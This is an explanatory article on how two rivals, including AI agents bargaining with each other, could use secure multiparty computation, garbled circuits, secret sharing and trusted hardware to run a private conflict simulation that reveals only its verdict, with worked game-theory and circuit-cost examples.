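# Secure multiparty computation and trusted hardware for running a conflict simulation privately

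## Why two rivals would want a simulation that reveals only its verdict

Private conflict simulation is a proposed way for two rivals to settle a dispute without fighting. They agree on a program that takes in each side's forces, weaknesses and plans and predicts who would win a war between them. They then accept the result, for example by dividing a disputed territory in proportion to each side's chance of winning. Each side has to enter secrets that the other could use against it, so the program must reveal only its prediction (the verdict).

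The proposal comes mainly from research on how advanced AI agents might bargain with one another. Its account of war comes from political science, and its tools come from cryptography and chip design. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a family of protocols that let parties jointly compute a function of their inputs while learning only its output. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor, designed to hide its contents even from the machine's owner. Whether two rivals need these tools depends on why they would fight.

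### The puzzle of costly war

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so a settlement that matches the war's likely result would leave both better off. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational leaders fail to reach such a settlement. In his model, state A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as fractions of the prize. War is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both sides therefore prefer a peaceful settlement if it gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this bargaining range is c_A + c_B, the total cost of the war.

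Suppose two rivals, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100, and war would cost each of them 20. If both accept that A would win with probability 0.6, war is worth 40 to A and 20 to B, and both would do better with a settlement that gives A between 40 and 80. Now suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.9, while B puts its own at 0.7. A then expects war to be worth 70, and B expects it to be worth 50. These add up to 120, so no split of the prize can give both sides what they expect from war.

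| A's estimate that A wins | B's estimate that B wins | War's value to A | War's value to B | Shares for A that beat war for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 40 | 20 | 40 to 80 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 55 | 40 | 55 to 60 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 70 | 50 | none |

As the middle row shows, some overconfidence is harmless. The range disappears only once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 1 + c_A + c_B or more, which here is 1.4. (The model also assumes that the sides can divide the prize and that they don't enjoy gambling on war. Fearon considers both assumptions mild, since states can usually make up a difference with money or with concessions on some other issue.)

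Fearon, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, argues that two fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. If their estimates conflict, at least one of them knows something the other doesn't. Analysts who are less than fully rational may also interpret the same facts differently, because war is complicated. A simulation that both sides agreed on would deal with both problems, since a single model given everything both sides know produces a single estimate.

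The verdict could be the probability itself or the winner of one simulated war, which amounts to a lottery. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024), give the example of two parties who replace a war over territory with a lottery that awards it to A with the probability that A would have won. With the numbers above, the lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so each side gains the 20 it would have lost by fighting. They also note that A might accept only this lottery while B holds out for even odds. Even if the sides agree about who would win, they still have to settle how to share the gains from peace.

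### Why the sides cannot simply show their cards

Rivals can fail to reach a bargain by talking, even when pooling their information would reveal one. Fearon argues that each side wants a good deal as well as a peaceful one, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and the other side, knowing this, has a reason to ignore its claims. A side may also want to hide real strengths, because an enemy who knows its plans will fight better.

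Japan faced both problems in 1904. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian positions, and its leaders knew how far a decade of reform had improved their own army. Telling the Russians that the army was good would have achieved nothing, since they had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have reduced its chances.

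It isn't clear how often states are in this position. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that soldiers and leaders have historically found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly and with little sacrifice. The simplest way to reconcile this with the Japanese case is to suppose that states can often show their general strength without giving up much, but lose a lot by revealing particular plans and weak points.

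DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, build that distinction into a small model of war. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of some territory, and a refusal means war. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak, and would like to prove its strength if the army is strong. But country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors assessing the army would see which. Country 1 would gain some amount z by striking the right place and lose more than z by striking the wrong one, so at even odds it does not strike. After an inspection it would know where to strike, so a strong country 2 keeps the inspectors out. If country 1 thinks a strong army sufficiently unlikely, it makes an offer that a strong country 2 rejects, and they fight, even though country 2 could have proved its strength.

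A side may want to hide a secret technology as well as a weak point. It might let a rival count its missiles but refuse to show the guidance system that makes them accurate, because the rival could copy or jam it. A good forecast of the war needs information about both.

### Binding oneself before the secrets come out

An early version of the proposal appeared in an online forum discussion about bargaining between AIs. One participant suggested that two AIs on the brink of war could commit in advance to accept the result of some other procedure that predicts the outcome, such as a simulated war or a real one limited to 1% of the universe. Another participant, with Fearon's argument in mind, replied with what they called an amateur hunch that if a lack of information is bad enough to make agents fight instead of bargaining, it may also make them fight instead of agreeing to exchange information.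 They proposed testing this by writing down a bargaining game with an extra opening move, in which both players can agree to reveal what they know, and seeing whether war still happens in equilibrium.

The hunch is partly right, because a weak side that its rival believes to be strong benefits from the mistake and does not want an accurate verdict. But its refusal is itself evidence of weakness. Economists call the resulting process unraveling. The strongest sides disclose, which makes silence look like weakness, so the next strongest disclose too, until only the weakest have any reason to stay silent. DiGiovanni and Clifton list conditions under which unraveling can fail, including costly disclosure and doubt about whether a side can prove what it knows. In their war example, it fails because a side that discloses exposes its weak point.

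A simulation that kept its inputs hidden would remove most of that drawback, which considerably weakens the forum reply but does not refute it. A strong side might still refuse because it distrusts the technology or worries about what a rival could infer from the verdict alone, so a refusal would not prove that a side is weak. Another comment in the same discussion raised a smaller problem, that asking for a procedure to check a hidden advantage reveals to the rival that there is one.

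DiGiovanni and Clifton studied a game with roughly the extra move that the forum reply called for. Each player has a type, which is the set of facts that only it knows. Before play, each player submits a device that determines what the player will do and to whom it will disclose its type. Both can depend on the devices that the others submit. In their proof, they use a device that discloses the player's type and carries out the player's part of an agreed plan if every other player has submitted the same device. If one player has submitted anything else, the device discloses nothing to that player and joins in punishing them.

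In the war example, the two countries would agree on a split that reflects country 2's true strength, and country 1 would agree not to attack the weak point. Country 2 allows inspection only if country 1's device already commits country 1 to this plan.

The result is a folk theorem, which describes every outcome that can arise in equilibrium. An outcome can arise if and only if some joint plan can produce it and every player, whatever its type, expects to do at least as well as it would under the harshest punishment the others could impose without revealing their own types to it. This includes every efficient settlement that meets the second condition. Earlier theorems for games with private information also required that players could not gain by lying about their types. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop that requirement because players in their game can stay silent but can disclose only the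 truth.

That is a strong assumption, and the theorem needs others. The players must start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is (a common prior), and they need a source of random numbers that they all trust. Their conditional commitments must be credible, and they must be able to punish a deviator without revealing their own secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no existing human institution or AI system has the transparency and commitment ability the theorem requires, and they present the result as an ideal to work towards.

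They go part of the way towards an implementation. A device that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is brittle, so they replace it with a program that runs the other side's program to see whether it would disclose and cooperate. To stop two such programs from running each other forever, each has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking at each level of nesting, and a shared random signal makes the copies do so together. A cheater can exploit this to gain at most u((1 − ε)^−2 − 1), where u is the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of u when ε = 0.01.

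Reading another agent's program may expose private information contained in its code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves into a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code, work out what each side has committed to do and disclose, and report only that to the originals. If a copy tried to send out something that the other side's device had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents. They mention MPC, among other tools, for building such a box. *Conditional Recall* (2025) and *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describe a similar commercial setup, in which AI agents inside a TEE assess an invention before anyone has paid for it.

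With conditional disclosure alone, as in the folk theorem, country 1 learns where the weak point is, and country 2 is safe only because country 1 keeps its commitment not to strike. If the copies instead settle the forecast inside the box and send out only the verdict, country 1 never learns the location, and country 2 no longer has to rely on that particular commitment.

### The ideal trusted party

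Cryptographers have a precise way to state what such a box should achieve. Let x be A's input and y be B's input, meaning all the private data that each side feeds in. Let r be a string of random bits that neither side controls, which stands for the luck of battle. The two sides publicly agree on a function F and want to learn the verdict

v = F(x, y; r)

and nothing more. "Nothing more" is harder to define than it looks. B may already know a good deal about A's forces from satellite pictures, and the verdict will tell it something further, so a rule that B must know nothing about x at the end would be hopeless.

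The standard solution, which Lindell (2017) sets out in detail in *How To Simulate It*, is to compare the real protocol with an imaginary one that is secure by construction. In the imaginary protocol, both sides privately give their inputs to an ideal trusted party, a referee whom nobody can corrupt. The referee picks r, computes F, gives out the verdict and forgets the rest. The real protocol is secure if a cheater can do no more harm in it than in the imaginary one.

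More exactly, take any efficient strategy that a cheater might use against the real protocol. There must be an efficient strategy for a cheater facing the referee that leads to the same results, in the sense that no efficient test can tell the two cases apart except with negligible probability. "Results" here covers both what the cheater ends up with and the verdict that the honest side receives. A definition that looked only at what the cheater sees would miss one who learned nothing but managed to corrupt the honest side's verdict. (Cryptographers call the cheater's strategy against the referee a "simulator". It has nothing to do with simulating a war.)

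The comparison also rules out cheating that doesn't require learning the other side's input. In Lindell's example, a cheater in a sealed-bid auction bids exactly one dollar more than the honest bidder without learning the honest bid. The equivalent here would be B declaring one more division than A has, whatever A has. This is impossible with the referee, because B must commit to an input without seeing A's, so a secure protocol must prevent it too.

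How hard the standard is to meet depends on the kind of cheating it covers. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but afterwards studies every message it received to try to learn more than it should. A protocol is secure against such a party if the party could have produced convincing fakes of those messages from only its own input and the verdict, because it then learns nothing from the real messages beyond what it could work out from those two things.

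A malicious party may do anything computationally feasible, such as sending malformed messages, swapping its input for another or stopping halfway. A protocol that is secure against semi-honest parties can fail under very slight misbehavior. Lindell notes that choosing one's "random" numbers non-randomly may be enough to break a protocol completely. Lindell considers the semi-honest standard adequate for parties who essentially trust each other and want to avoid accidental leaks. Two powers preparing for war lack that trust, so the malicious standard is the relevant one for them. Designers often meet it by building a semi-honest protocol first and then strengthening it.

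Even a protocol that fully meets the malicious standard is only as good as the referee it imitates, and that referee accepts whatever inputs it receives. If B invents three armored divisions, the referee computes the outcome of the war as if those divisions existed. The protocol still meets the definition, because a correct result is defined as one that follows from the input B sent, even if that input is false.

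The referee also has no information about war beyond what is in F, so if F is a bad model, the protocol will deliver a bad forecast even when it runs correctly. Because war is costly, a settlement can survive some error in the forecast. Suppose the sides divide a prize of 100 according to the verdict, so that a verdict of 0.6 gives A 60, and war would cost A 20. If A's true chance of winning is 0.7, fighting is worth only 50 to it, and it still prefers the settlement. If its true chance is 0.9 and it has worked this out for itself, fighting is worth 70, and it would do better to reject the settlement. In this example, the settlement survives an error of up to 20 percentage points.

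Finally, the referee cannot make either side obey. Fearon treats this as a separate cause of war, which can operate even when the two sides agree completely about their chances. Suppose A would win with probability 0.6 if both sides attacked at once, but with probability 0.85 if it struck first and only 0.35 if B did. Striking first is then worth 65 to A and 45 to B, so A will keep the peace only if its share is at least 65, and B only if A's share is at most 55. No share meets both conditions. Even if both sides believed a flawless simulation's verdict of 0.6 and preferred a 60–40 split to an open war, each would still do better by attacking the other before the split took effect.

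## Writing the conflict model as a circuit

The ideal referee can compute any function F of the two sides' inputs. A real protocol needs F in a more restricted form, usually a circuit. This is a fixed network of simple gates that data pass through once on the way from the inputs to the verdict. Two kinds of gate are enough. An XOR gate outputs 1 if its two input bits differ, and an AND gate outputs 1 if both are 1. In the most common protocols each side can process XOR gates on its own, but AND gates require the sides to exchange data, so designers measure a circuit by counting its AND gates. (Some protocols work on whole numbers instead of bits. Additions are then cheap and multiplications expensive.)

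### What the sides settle in public

Both sides run the circuit, so both can read the model of war it contains. Anything secret about how a side fights therefore has to enter as data. Suppose A has a missile that B doesn't know about. A can't ask for a part of the circuit that deals with this missile without revealing it. But the sides could agree on fifty generic weapon slots each, with fields for range, accuracy and number, and A could enter the missile's details in one of them. This works only for weapons that the agreed fields can describe. If A's secret is a completely new kind of weapon, asking for a field to describe it would reveal it.

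The length of an input can also reveal information. If A enters a list of 312 units, B learns how many units A has. The sides therefore fix the length in advance, for example at 1,000 entries, and fill the unused entries with zeros.

The two sides can save work by agreeing on what isn't secret. Brandon, Stillman and colleagues (2026), in *The Final Security Frontier*, wrote a private collision-avoidance program for two satellites flying close together. They left the satellites' positions public, since each satellite can observe the other's, and hid the data that would reveal how good the sensors are. A conflict model could likewise leave data on large bases public, provided both sides accept the same figures.

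### Removing steps that depend on secrets

Ordinary programs contain steps that would leak secrets if two rivals, A and B, ran them together. A program might loop until one army has no units left, so if it stopped after 12 rounds, both sides would learn that the simulated war was short. It might run a counterattack routine only if A has kept a reserve, and B would see whether the routine ran. It might also look up the terrain at A's planned landing site, and B would see which map entry it read.

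Each of these has a replacement. The loop becomes a fixed number of rounds, large enough for the longest war the model allows, and the extra rounds leave a finished war unchanged. For a branch, the circuit computes both results, x and y, and then uses the secret condition b to select one of them:

y ⊕ (b ∧ (x ⊕ y))

Here ⊕ stands for XOR and ∧ for AND. The formula gives x if b is 1 and y if b is 0, using one AND gate per bit. The selection takes little computation, but the sides must compute both branches every time.

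Table lookups are harder. The simplest method scans the whole table and keeps only the wanted entry. For a map with 10,000 cells of 32 bits each, a single lookup then takes about 320,000 AND gates. Oblivious RAM, also called oblivious memory, works better for very large tables. One common design stores the entries in a binary tree and assigns each entry to a random leaf. To read an entry, the program reads everything on the path from the root to that leaf, then assigns the entry to a new random leaf. An observer sees only random paths, even if the program reads the same entry twice. A tree with a million entries has about twenty levels, so each lookup reads only a tiny part of it. But the program must also keep a secret record of where each entry is, and this overhead means that a plain scan takes less work for small tables.

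*Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi, 2025) uses the simpler replacements in a program that negotiates for several agents. The program caps the search at 100 rounds, chooses between the old and new proposals without branching, and finds the item to change by comparing a secret index with every position in the list.

The number format also affects the circuit. Most scientific software uses floating-point numbers, which store a value and a separate exponent. To add two of them, a computer shifts one by an amount that depends on both exponents, so if the exponents are secret, the circuit has to allow for every possible shift. Fixed-point numbers keep the binary point in the same place, so adding them is integer addition, but the designers have to know in advance how large and precise the values will be. Brandon and colleagues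 used 33 bits before the point and 30 after it, enough for values in the billions with a resolution of about a billionth.

They also found that their software's built-in method for inverting matrices was unstable even for inputs of around 10, and had to write their own. Such an error would be hard to spot in a private war forecast because nobody can look at the intermediate values, so the two sides would need to test the circuit on invented armies first.

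### Lanchester's square law: one comparison

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple model of battle in which every unit can fire at every enemy unit. Let a and b be the numbers of units that A and B have left. Let α be the rate at which one of A's units destroys B's units, and β the rate at which one of B's units destroys A's. Then

da/dt = −βb and db/dt = −αa.

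The quantity αa² − βb² stays constant during the battle, because its derivative is −2αβab + 2αβab = 0. If it is positive at the start, B runs out of units first. A therefore wins if

αa² > βb².

Under Lanchester's square law, a side's strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. Suppose A has 1,000 units with an effectiveness of 1, and B has 700 units that are twice as effective. A's strength is 1,000,000 and B's is 980,000, so A wins with about 141 units left.

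Each side can compute its own score alone, and the only joint step is to find out which score is larger. This is the millionaires' problem, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao used to introduce secure computation in 1982. In it, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have.

The circuit for it is tiny. It goes through the two scores from the lowest bit to the highest and keeps one extra bit, c, which is 1 if A's score is larger on the bits so far. When it reaches bits x and y, it replaces c with

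x ⊕ ((x ⊕ c) ∧ (y ⊕ c)).

If x and y differ, the new c equals x; otherwise, c doesn't change. Each step takes one AND gate, so comparing two 64-bit scores takes 64 AND gates.

The shortcut works only if A can calculate the effectiveness of its units on its own, but that effectiveness also depends on B's defenses. The shortcut can still work if B's armor halves the damage from all of A's weapons, because B can double its own score instead. But if A has a jammer that defeats one type of radar, the jammer's value depends on whether B uses that type, and neither side can compute a score without knowing the other's secret.

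### Ten sites: secrets that interact

A small Colonel Blotto game shows why such secrets need a joint computation. In this game, each side secretly spreads 100 units over ten sites. The side with more units at a site takes it, and the side that takes more sites wins. To keep the circuit simple, B takes any tied site and wins if each side takes five.

A number between 0 and 100 fits in 7 bits, so the circuit needs the following gates:

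| Step | AND gates |
| --- | --- |
| Compare the two sides' units at each of ten sites (10 × 7) | 70 |
| Count the sites that A takes | 8 |
| Test whether the count is at least 6 | 2 |
| Total | 80 |

The count takes only eight AND gates, because one is enough to add two or three bits and ten bits take eight such additions. The circuit should also check that each side has used exactly 100 units, since B could otherwise enter 127, the largest 7-bit number, at every site. Adding up ten numbers and testing the total takes roughly another 80 AND gates per side, so checking both sides takes about twice as many AND gates as computing the result of the game.

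The sides can't replace this circuit with one score each. Consider three ways to spread 100 units:

| Plan | Sites 1–4 | Sites 5–6 | Sites 7–10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even | 10 each | 10 each | 10 each |
| Concentrated | 16 each | 16 each | 1 each |
| Counter | 17 each | 0 each | 8 each |

Concentrated beats Even by six sites to four, Counter beats Concentrated eight to two, and Even beats Counter six to four. If each plan had a score and the higher score won, Counter would have to score above Concentrated, Concentrated above Even, and Even above Counter, which is impossible. Giving A and B different scoring rules leads to the same cycle.

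Whether an attack succeeds often depends on where the defenders are, so working out the result requires both sides' plans. The circuit combines the plans without revealing them. It also has to hide who took each site, because the loser would learn from those results where its rival was strong.

### Random attrition: four billion gates

Neither of these models includes luck. A more realistic one might simulate the war in 100 steps and draw two random numbers, r and s, at each step:

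new a = a − β·b·r

new b = b − α·a·s

Since α and β are secret, each step takes four multiplications of secret numbers. Long multiplication of two 32-bit numbers, keeping the lowest 32 bits of the result, needs 528 AND gates to form the partial products and 465 to add them up, or roughly 1,000 in total. (Fixed-point numbers usually need some of the higher bits too, which can bring the cost close to 2,000.) To estimate the probability that A wins, the circuit repeats the war 10,000 times with new random numbers and counts A's victories. The total is

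10,000 runs × 100 steps × 4 multiplications × 1,000 AND gates = 4 billion AND gates.

Everything else is small by comparison. Stopping a destroyed army from going below zero adds about 3%. But the runs use two million random numbers, which neither side may control or predict.

The sides may not need 10,000 runs. The table assumes that A's true chance of winning in the model is 0.6:

| Runs | AND gates | Typical sampling error |
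| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 4 billion | 0.5 percentage points |
| 100 | 40 million | 5 percentage points |
| 1 | 400,000 | not an estimate |

The settlement in the earlier example could survive an error of up to 20 points, so a hundred runs would be plenty. The sampling error would almost never be that large, and the main danger would be a bad model. If the sides have agreed to a lottery in place of the war, a single run is enough, and it needs a ten-thousandth of the gates.

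This model is still crude, with no geography and no commanders who react to events. Using neural networks to simulate commanders' decisions would make the circuit much larger.

### What researchers have computed privately

The largest private simulation among the close precedents, in *Private Agent-Based Modeling* (Chopra, Quera-Bofarull et al., 2024), models the spread of a disease among more than 150,000 people in Oxford over 60 daily steps. Each simulated person is a separate participant who keeps their own health and contacts private. To find out whether they catch the disease, a person needs to know how many of their contacts have it. Each contact splits their answer into random pieces that reveal nothing separately, and the protocol adds all the pieces to get the total. The person then updates their own state without further help. A central server uses the same method to count infections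 across the city.

This design handles so many people because the only joint operation is addition. It assumes semi-honest participants, and Chopra and colleagues report no running times. It wouldn't work for a war between two powers, because a sum hides one person's number only when many others contribute. If only A and B contribute, A can subtract its own number from the total to get B's. Each person also learns a new total every day, whereas two rivals should learn nothing before the verdict.

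Sakuma and colleagues' negotiation program keeps all its intermediate results secret. The agents choose a package of items within a fixed budget, and each agent puts a private value on every item. The program starts with a random package, adds or removes one item at a time, and keeps the change if it raises the total value to all the agents. It sometimes accepts a worse package so that the search doesn't get stuck. The usual rule for when to do this uses an exponential, which takes a lot of computation to evaluate privately, so the program uses a table of fixed thresholds instead. At the end, it reveals only the final package and its total value.

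An earlier protocol hid the agents' values but revealed every package it tried, so an observer could infer what the agents wanted. Hiding the packages as well increased the time for a 17-agent negotiation from 677 seconds to 10,659 seconds (about three hours), and the communication from 71 gigabytes to 2.3 terabytes. With two agents, the steps that Sakuma and colleagues timed took about 61 seconds. All of these tests ran on one laptop, so the times don't include network delays.

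Two rivals could use something similar to divide the gains from peace once they had a forecast of the war. But the program maximizes total value, which gives an agent a reason to exaggerate how much it wants things. It also relies on three semi-honest mediators, and two of them could recover everyone's secrets by working together. Rivals preparing for war would struggle to find mediators they both trusted.

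Satellite collisions are the closest match. Two operators each know their own satellite's path precisely and want to keep it private, but both need the probability of a crash. Kamm and Willemson (2013), in *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis*, built floating-point operations for this purpose. Hemenway, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities*, designed a protocol that the two operators can run without a third party. It numerically approximates the probability, a complicated double integral, in a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. Hemenway and colleagues proved the protocol secure against semi-honest operators and showed how to add authentication codes that guard against cheating. *Encrypted Computation of Collision Probability for Secure Satellite Conjunction Analysis* (2025) proposes estimating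 the probability from many random trials, which is closer to the attrition model.

ShareSat, a system that the Estonian company Cybernetica is developing with the European Space Agency, divides the work among three servers. It is secure if the servers follow the protocol and don't share the data they receive. *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat* (Varkel, 2026) reports that analyzing one close approach takes about seven minutes. Varkel also measured how much longer greater accuracy takes in the step that estimates where a satellite is between two recorded positions. An estimate from two recorded points took 1.7 milliseconds and was wrong by 15 kilometers on average. Using six points took 15.6 milliseconds and cut the error to 3 centimeters. By October 2025, Cybernetica had validated ShareSat in the laboratory and was looking for a company to use it in a real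 collision-avoidance service.

Only Brandon and colleagues measured how much protection against a malicious party slows a two-party satellite calculation. They ran their collision-avoidance program on small computers of a kind that can survive in orbit, with a slow connection between them. It took 7.38 seconds with the fastest semi-honest protocol and 965 seconds with the fastest malicious one, about 130 times as long. The malicious protocol was too slow for satellites that may need to change course within five minutes. Two powers deciding whether to go to war could easily wait 16 minutes, but their model would probably be far larger than this program, which computes a single steering command.

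Satellite operators can also agree on the physics, while experts disagree about how to model a war. Both operators want to avoid a crash, and one that lied about its orbit would put its own satellite at risk. In a conflict simulation, however, a side could gain territory by exaggerating its strength.

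## Joint computation by garbled circuits and secret sharing

Once two rivals have agreed on a circuit, they need to run it without either seeing the other's data. With a garbled circuit, one side encrypts the whole circuit and the other works through it without knowing which values it is handling. With secret sharing, the sides split every number into random pieces and calculate with the pieces. Either method can run any circuit, but they put different demands on the network, and in their basic forms both let a malicious rival corrupt the verdict.

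### Garbling an AND gate

In the method Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s, A (the garbler) encrypts the circuit and B (the evaluator) runs it. *Think Locally Before Computing Jointly* (Yu, Jin and De Micheli, 2026) describes the modern version.

One AND gate in a war model can take a secret bit from each side. A's bit x is 1 if A plans to attack through a mountain pass, and B's bit y is 1 if B has left the pass unguarded. The output z is 1 if the attack gets through.

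A starts by making up two random 128-bit strings, or labels, for every wire in the circuit. On the x wire, X0 stands for 0 and X1 stands for 1, and the other wires have labels Y0, Y1, Z0 and Z1. The labels look alike to B. A also attaches a pointer bit to each label, so that B will know which row of the gate's table to open. The two labels of a wire get opposite pointers, and A decides at random which gets which. Suppose X1 and Y0 get pointer 0, and X0 and Y1 get pointer 1. The table is then:

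| Pointers | Labels that open the row | Label inside | What it means (known only to A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | X1 and Y0 | Z0 | A attacks a guarded pass and fails |
| 0, 1 | X1 and Y1 | Z1 | A attacks an unguarded pass and gets through |
| 1, 0 | X0 and Y0 | Z0 | A does not attack |
| 1, 1 | X0 and Y1 | Z0 | A does not attack |

To encrypt the second row, A computes

F(X1) ⊕ F(Y1) ⊕ Z1,

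where F is a function whose output looks random. (F also takes in the numbers of the gate and the row, so that no two rows use the same random-looking string.) Anyone who holds both X1 and Y1 can compute the first two terms and cancel them out, which leaves Z1. Anyone who lacks either label sees only noise.

B now needs one label for each input wire. A can send X1, because B can't tell whether it stands for 0 or 1. Getting Y1 to B is harder. If B asked for it, A would learn that the pass is unguarded. If A sent both Y0 and Y1, B could open two rows and compare their labels. The labels match only if x is 0, so B would learn whether A plans to attack.

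Oblivious transfer solves this problem. It lets a receiver get one of two messages without learning the other, and without the sender learning which one the receiver chose. In a simple version, B sends A two public keys but has the private key for only one of them. A encrypts Y0 with the first key and Y1 with the second, and B can decrypt only the one it wants. The two keys look equally random, so A can't tell which message B chose. This version works only if B generates the keys honestly, and stronger versions include checks. Public-key encryption is slow, but the sides can extend a small number of these transfers into millions using much faster operations. According to Yu and colleagues, most of the overhead comes from a fixed set-up, and each further input bit adds little.

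B holds X1 and Y1, whose pointers are 0 and 1, so it opens the second row and finds Z1. B doesn't know that Z1 stands for 1, but it can use Z1 to open a row in the next gate. It repeats this until it has one label for the verdict. A reveals what the labels mean for that last wire only, so B can read only the verdict. B then returns the label to A. B could stay silent, but it can't lie about the verdict, because it would have to guess a 128-bit string it has never seen.

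A garbled circuit is safe to use only once. If B ran it again with a different input, B would collect both labels for some wires and could open rows it was not meant to see. A therefore has to garble the whole circuit again each time the sides repeat the simulation with new data.

XOR gates need no table. A picks the labels so that the two labels on every wire differ by the same secret string Δ (X1 = X0 ⊕ Δ). To evaluate an XOR gate, B XORs the two labels it holds. If both inputs are 1, the two copies of Δ cancel, and the result is the label for 0, the correct output.

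An AND gate with four 16-byte rows takes 64 bytes. The half-gates method cuts this to 32 by splitting the gate into two simpler 16-byte gates, in each of which one side knows one input. Rosulek and Roy's *Three Halves Make a Whole* reduces the total to 197 bits, or about 25 bytes, by cutting the labels in half and handling the halves separately.

The sides can also leave some gates out. If A knows both inputs to a gate, it can compute the result alone and enter that instead. Yu and colleagues wrote a program that rearranges circuits to create as many such gates as possible, and it reduced the garbling needed for one processor-like circuit by 39%. Rivals could not safely do this with every gate. A gate that checks whether A has entered a legal number of units depends only on A's data, but if A evaluated it alone, A could falsely report that the check had passed.

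### Multiplying numbers that neither side can see

In secret sharing, both sides have the same role. Suppose they work with remainders after division by 101, and A wants to enter x = 7. A picks a random number, say 48, and sends it to B as B's share. A keeps 60, because 60 + 48 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 7. B's share is random, so it reveals nothing about x. B enters y = 5 in the same way.

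To add x and y, each side adds its own two shares, and no messages are necessary. Multiplication uses three other shared numbers, a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = ab. These numbers are called a Beaver triple, after the cryptographer Donald Beaver, who introduced the technique in 1991. In this example the triple is (3, 4, 12), though neither side knows these values at the start.

| Number | A's share | B's share |
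| --- | --- | --- |
| x = 7 | 60 | 48 |
| y = 5 | 90 | 16 |
| a = 3 | 20 | 84 |
| b = 4 | 71 | 34 |
| c = 12 | 77 | 36 |

The sides subtract their shares of a from their shares of x, exchange the results and add them up. This reveals x − a = 4. They do the same with y and b, which reveals y − b = 1. The product follows from the identity

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b),

which here gives 12 + 4·4 + 1·3 + 4·1 = 35.

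Each side puts its own shares of a, b and c into the formula, and one of them adds the last term. A gets 82 and B gets 54, which add up to 136 and leave a remainder of 35 when divided by 101. They can use these shares in the next calculation without revealing the 35 to anyone.

Publishing the 4 does not reveal x, because B doesn't know a, and for every possible x there is exactly one a that would have produced a 4. But the sides must use each triple only once. If they used the same a to hide two numbers, anyone could subtract one published value from the other and learn the difference between the numbers.

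Triples don't depend on the inputs, so the sides can make them in advance. Two powers could stockpile them in peacetime for use in a crisis. In one method, A encrypts its share of a with a scheme that allows some arithmetic on encrypted numbers. B multiplies the encrypted number by its own share of b, adds a random number and sends the result back. When A decrypts it, the two sides hold shares of the product of A's share of a and B's share of b. They repeat this with the roles reversed, and each works out the remaining terms alone. *SoK* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025), a survey and experimental comparison of MPC protocols, describes this method and another that uses oblivious transfer.

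The same technique works for circuits made of bits. XOR is addition with remainders after division by 2, and AND is multiplication.

### Bandwidth and delay

| | Garbled circuits | Secret sharing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of exchanges | A few, whatever the size of the circuit | One for each layer of multiplications |
| Data sent | 32 bytes per AND gate | 32 bytes per multiplication of 64-bit numbers, plus the cost of making the triple |
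| Main bottleneck | Bandwidth | Network delay |

In a garbled circuit, A sends the tables in one stream, and B can evaluate the first gates while the tables for later gates are still arriving. With secret sharing, the sides can't start a multiplication until they have its inputs, so they keep waiting for each other.

Suppose each of the 100 steps in the random attrition model takes 20 exchanges, including those needed for rounding and for stopping a destroyed army from going below zero. The 10,000 runs can go in parallel, so the whole simulation takes about 2,000 exchanges. The sides would wait about 200 seconds in total if each exchange takes a tenth of a second, as it might between continents, but only about 0.02 seconds if each takes ten microseconds, as it might between neighboring buildings.

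Secret sharing sends much less data than garbled circuits for this model, because one multiplication replaces a thousand or more AND gates. The model's 4 million multiplications take about 128 megabytes with secret sharing, not counting the rounding and the triples, and about a thousand times as much with garbled circuits.

In *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025) adapted existing software for both methods to very fast local networks. The changes that sped up garbled circuits made secret sharing slower than it had been on an ordinary network connection. Secret sharing became faster only after they redesigned it to send each small message immediately, and it was then about ten times as fast as the original.

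The best choice also depends on the model. De Viti and colleagues tested 25 protocols on four common tasks and found that none was best overall. Among semi-honest protocols, Yao's was the quickest at comparing numbers, which is most of what the Colonel Blotto circuit does. Protocols that share whole numbers were better at multiplying matrices, and the attrition model is also mostly multiplication. When the network was limited to low speeds, a three-party protocol that protects against malicious parties was faster than Yao's even at comparisons. Some systems switch between garbled circuits and secret sharing during a calculation, which is faster overall if the conversions take less time than the switching saves.

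### The attrition model in gigabytes

At 32 bytes per gate, A has to send B 128 gigabytes for the full attrition model, with its 4 billion AND gates.

| Runs | Half-gates | Three-halves | Time for half-gates at 1 gigabit per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 128 GB | 98.5 GB | 17 minutes |
| 100 | 1.3 GB | 1 GB | 10 seconds |
| 1 | 13 MB | 10 MB | 0.1 seconds |

These are manageable amounts. B can throw away each table after using it, so it never has to store the full 128 gigabytes.

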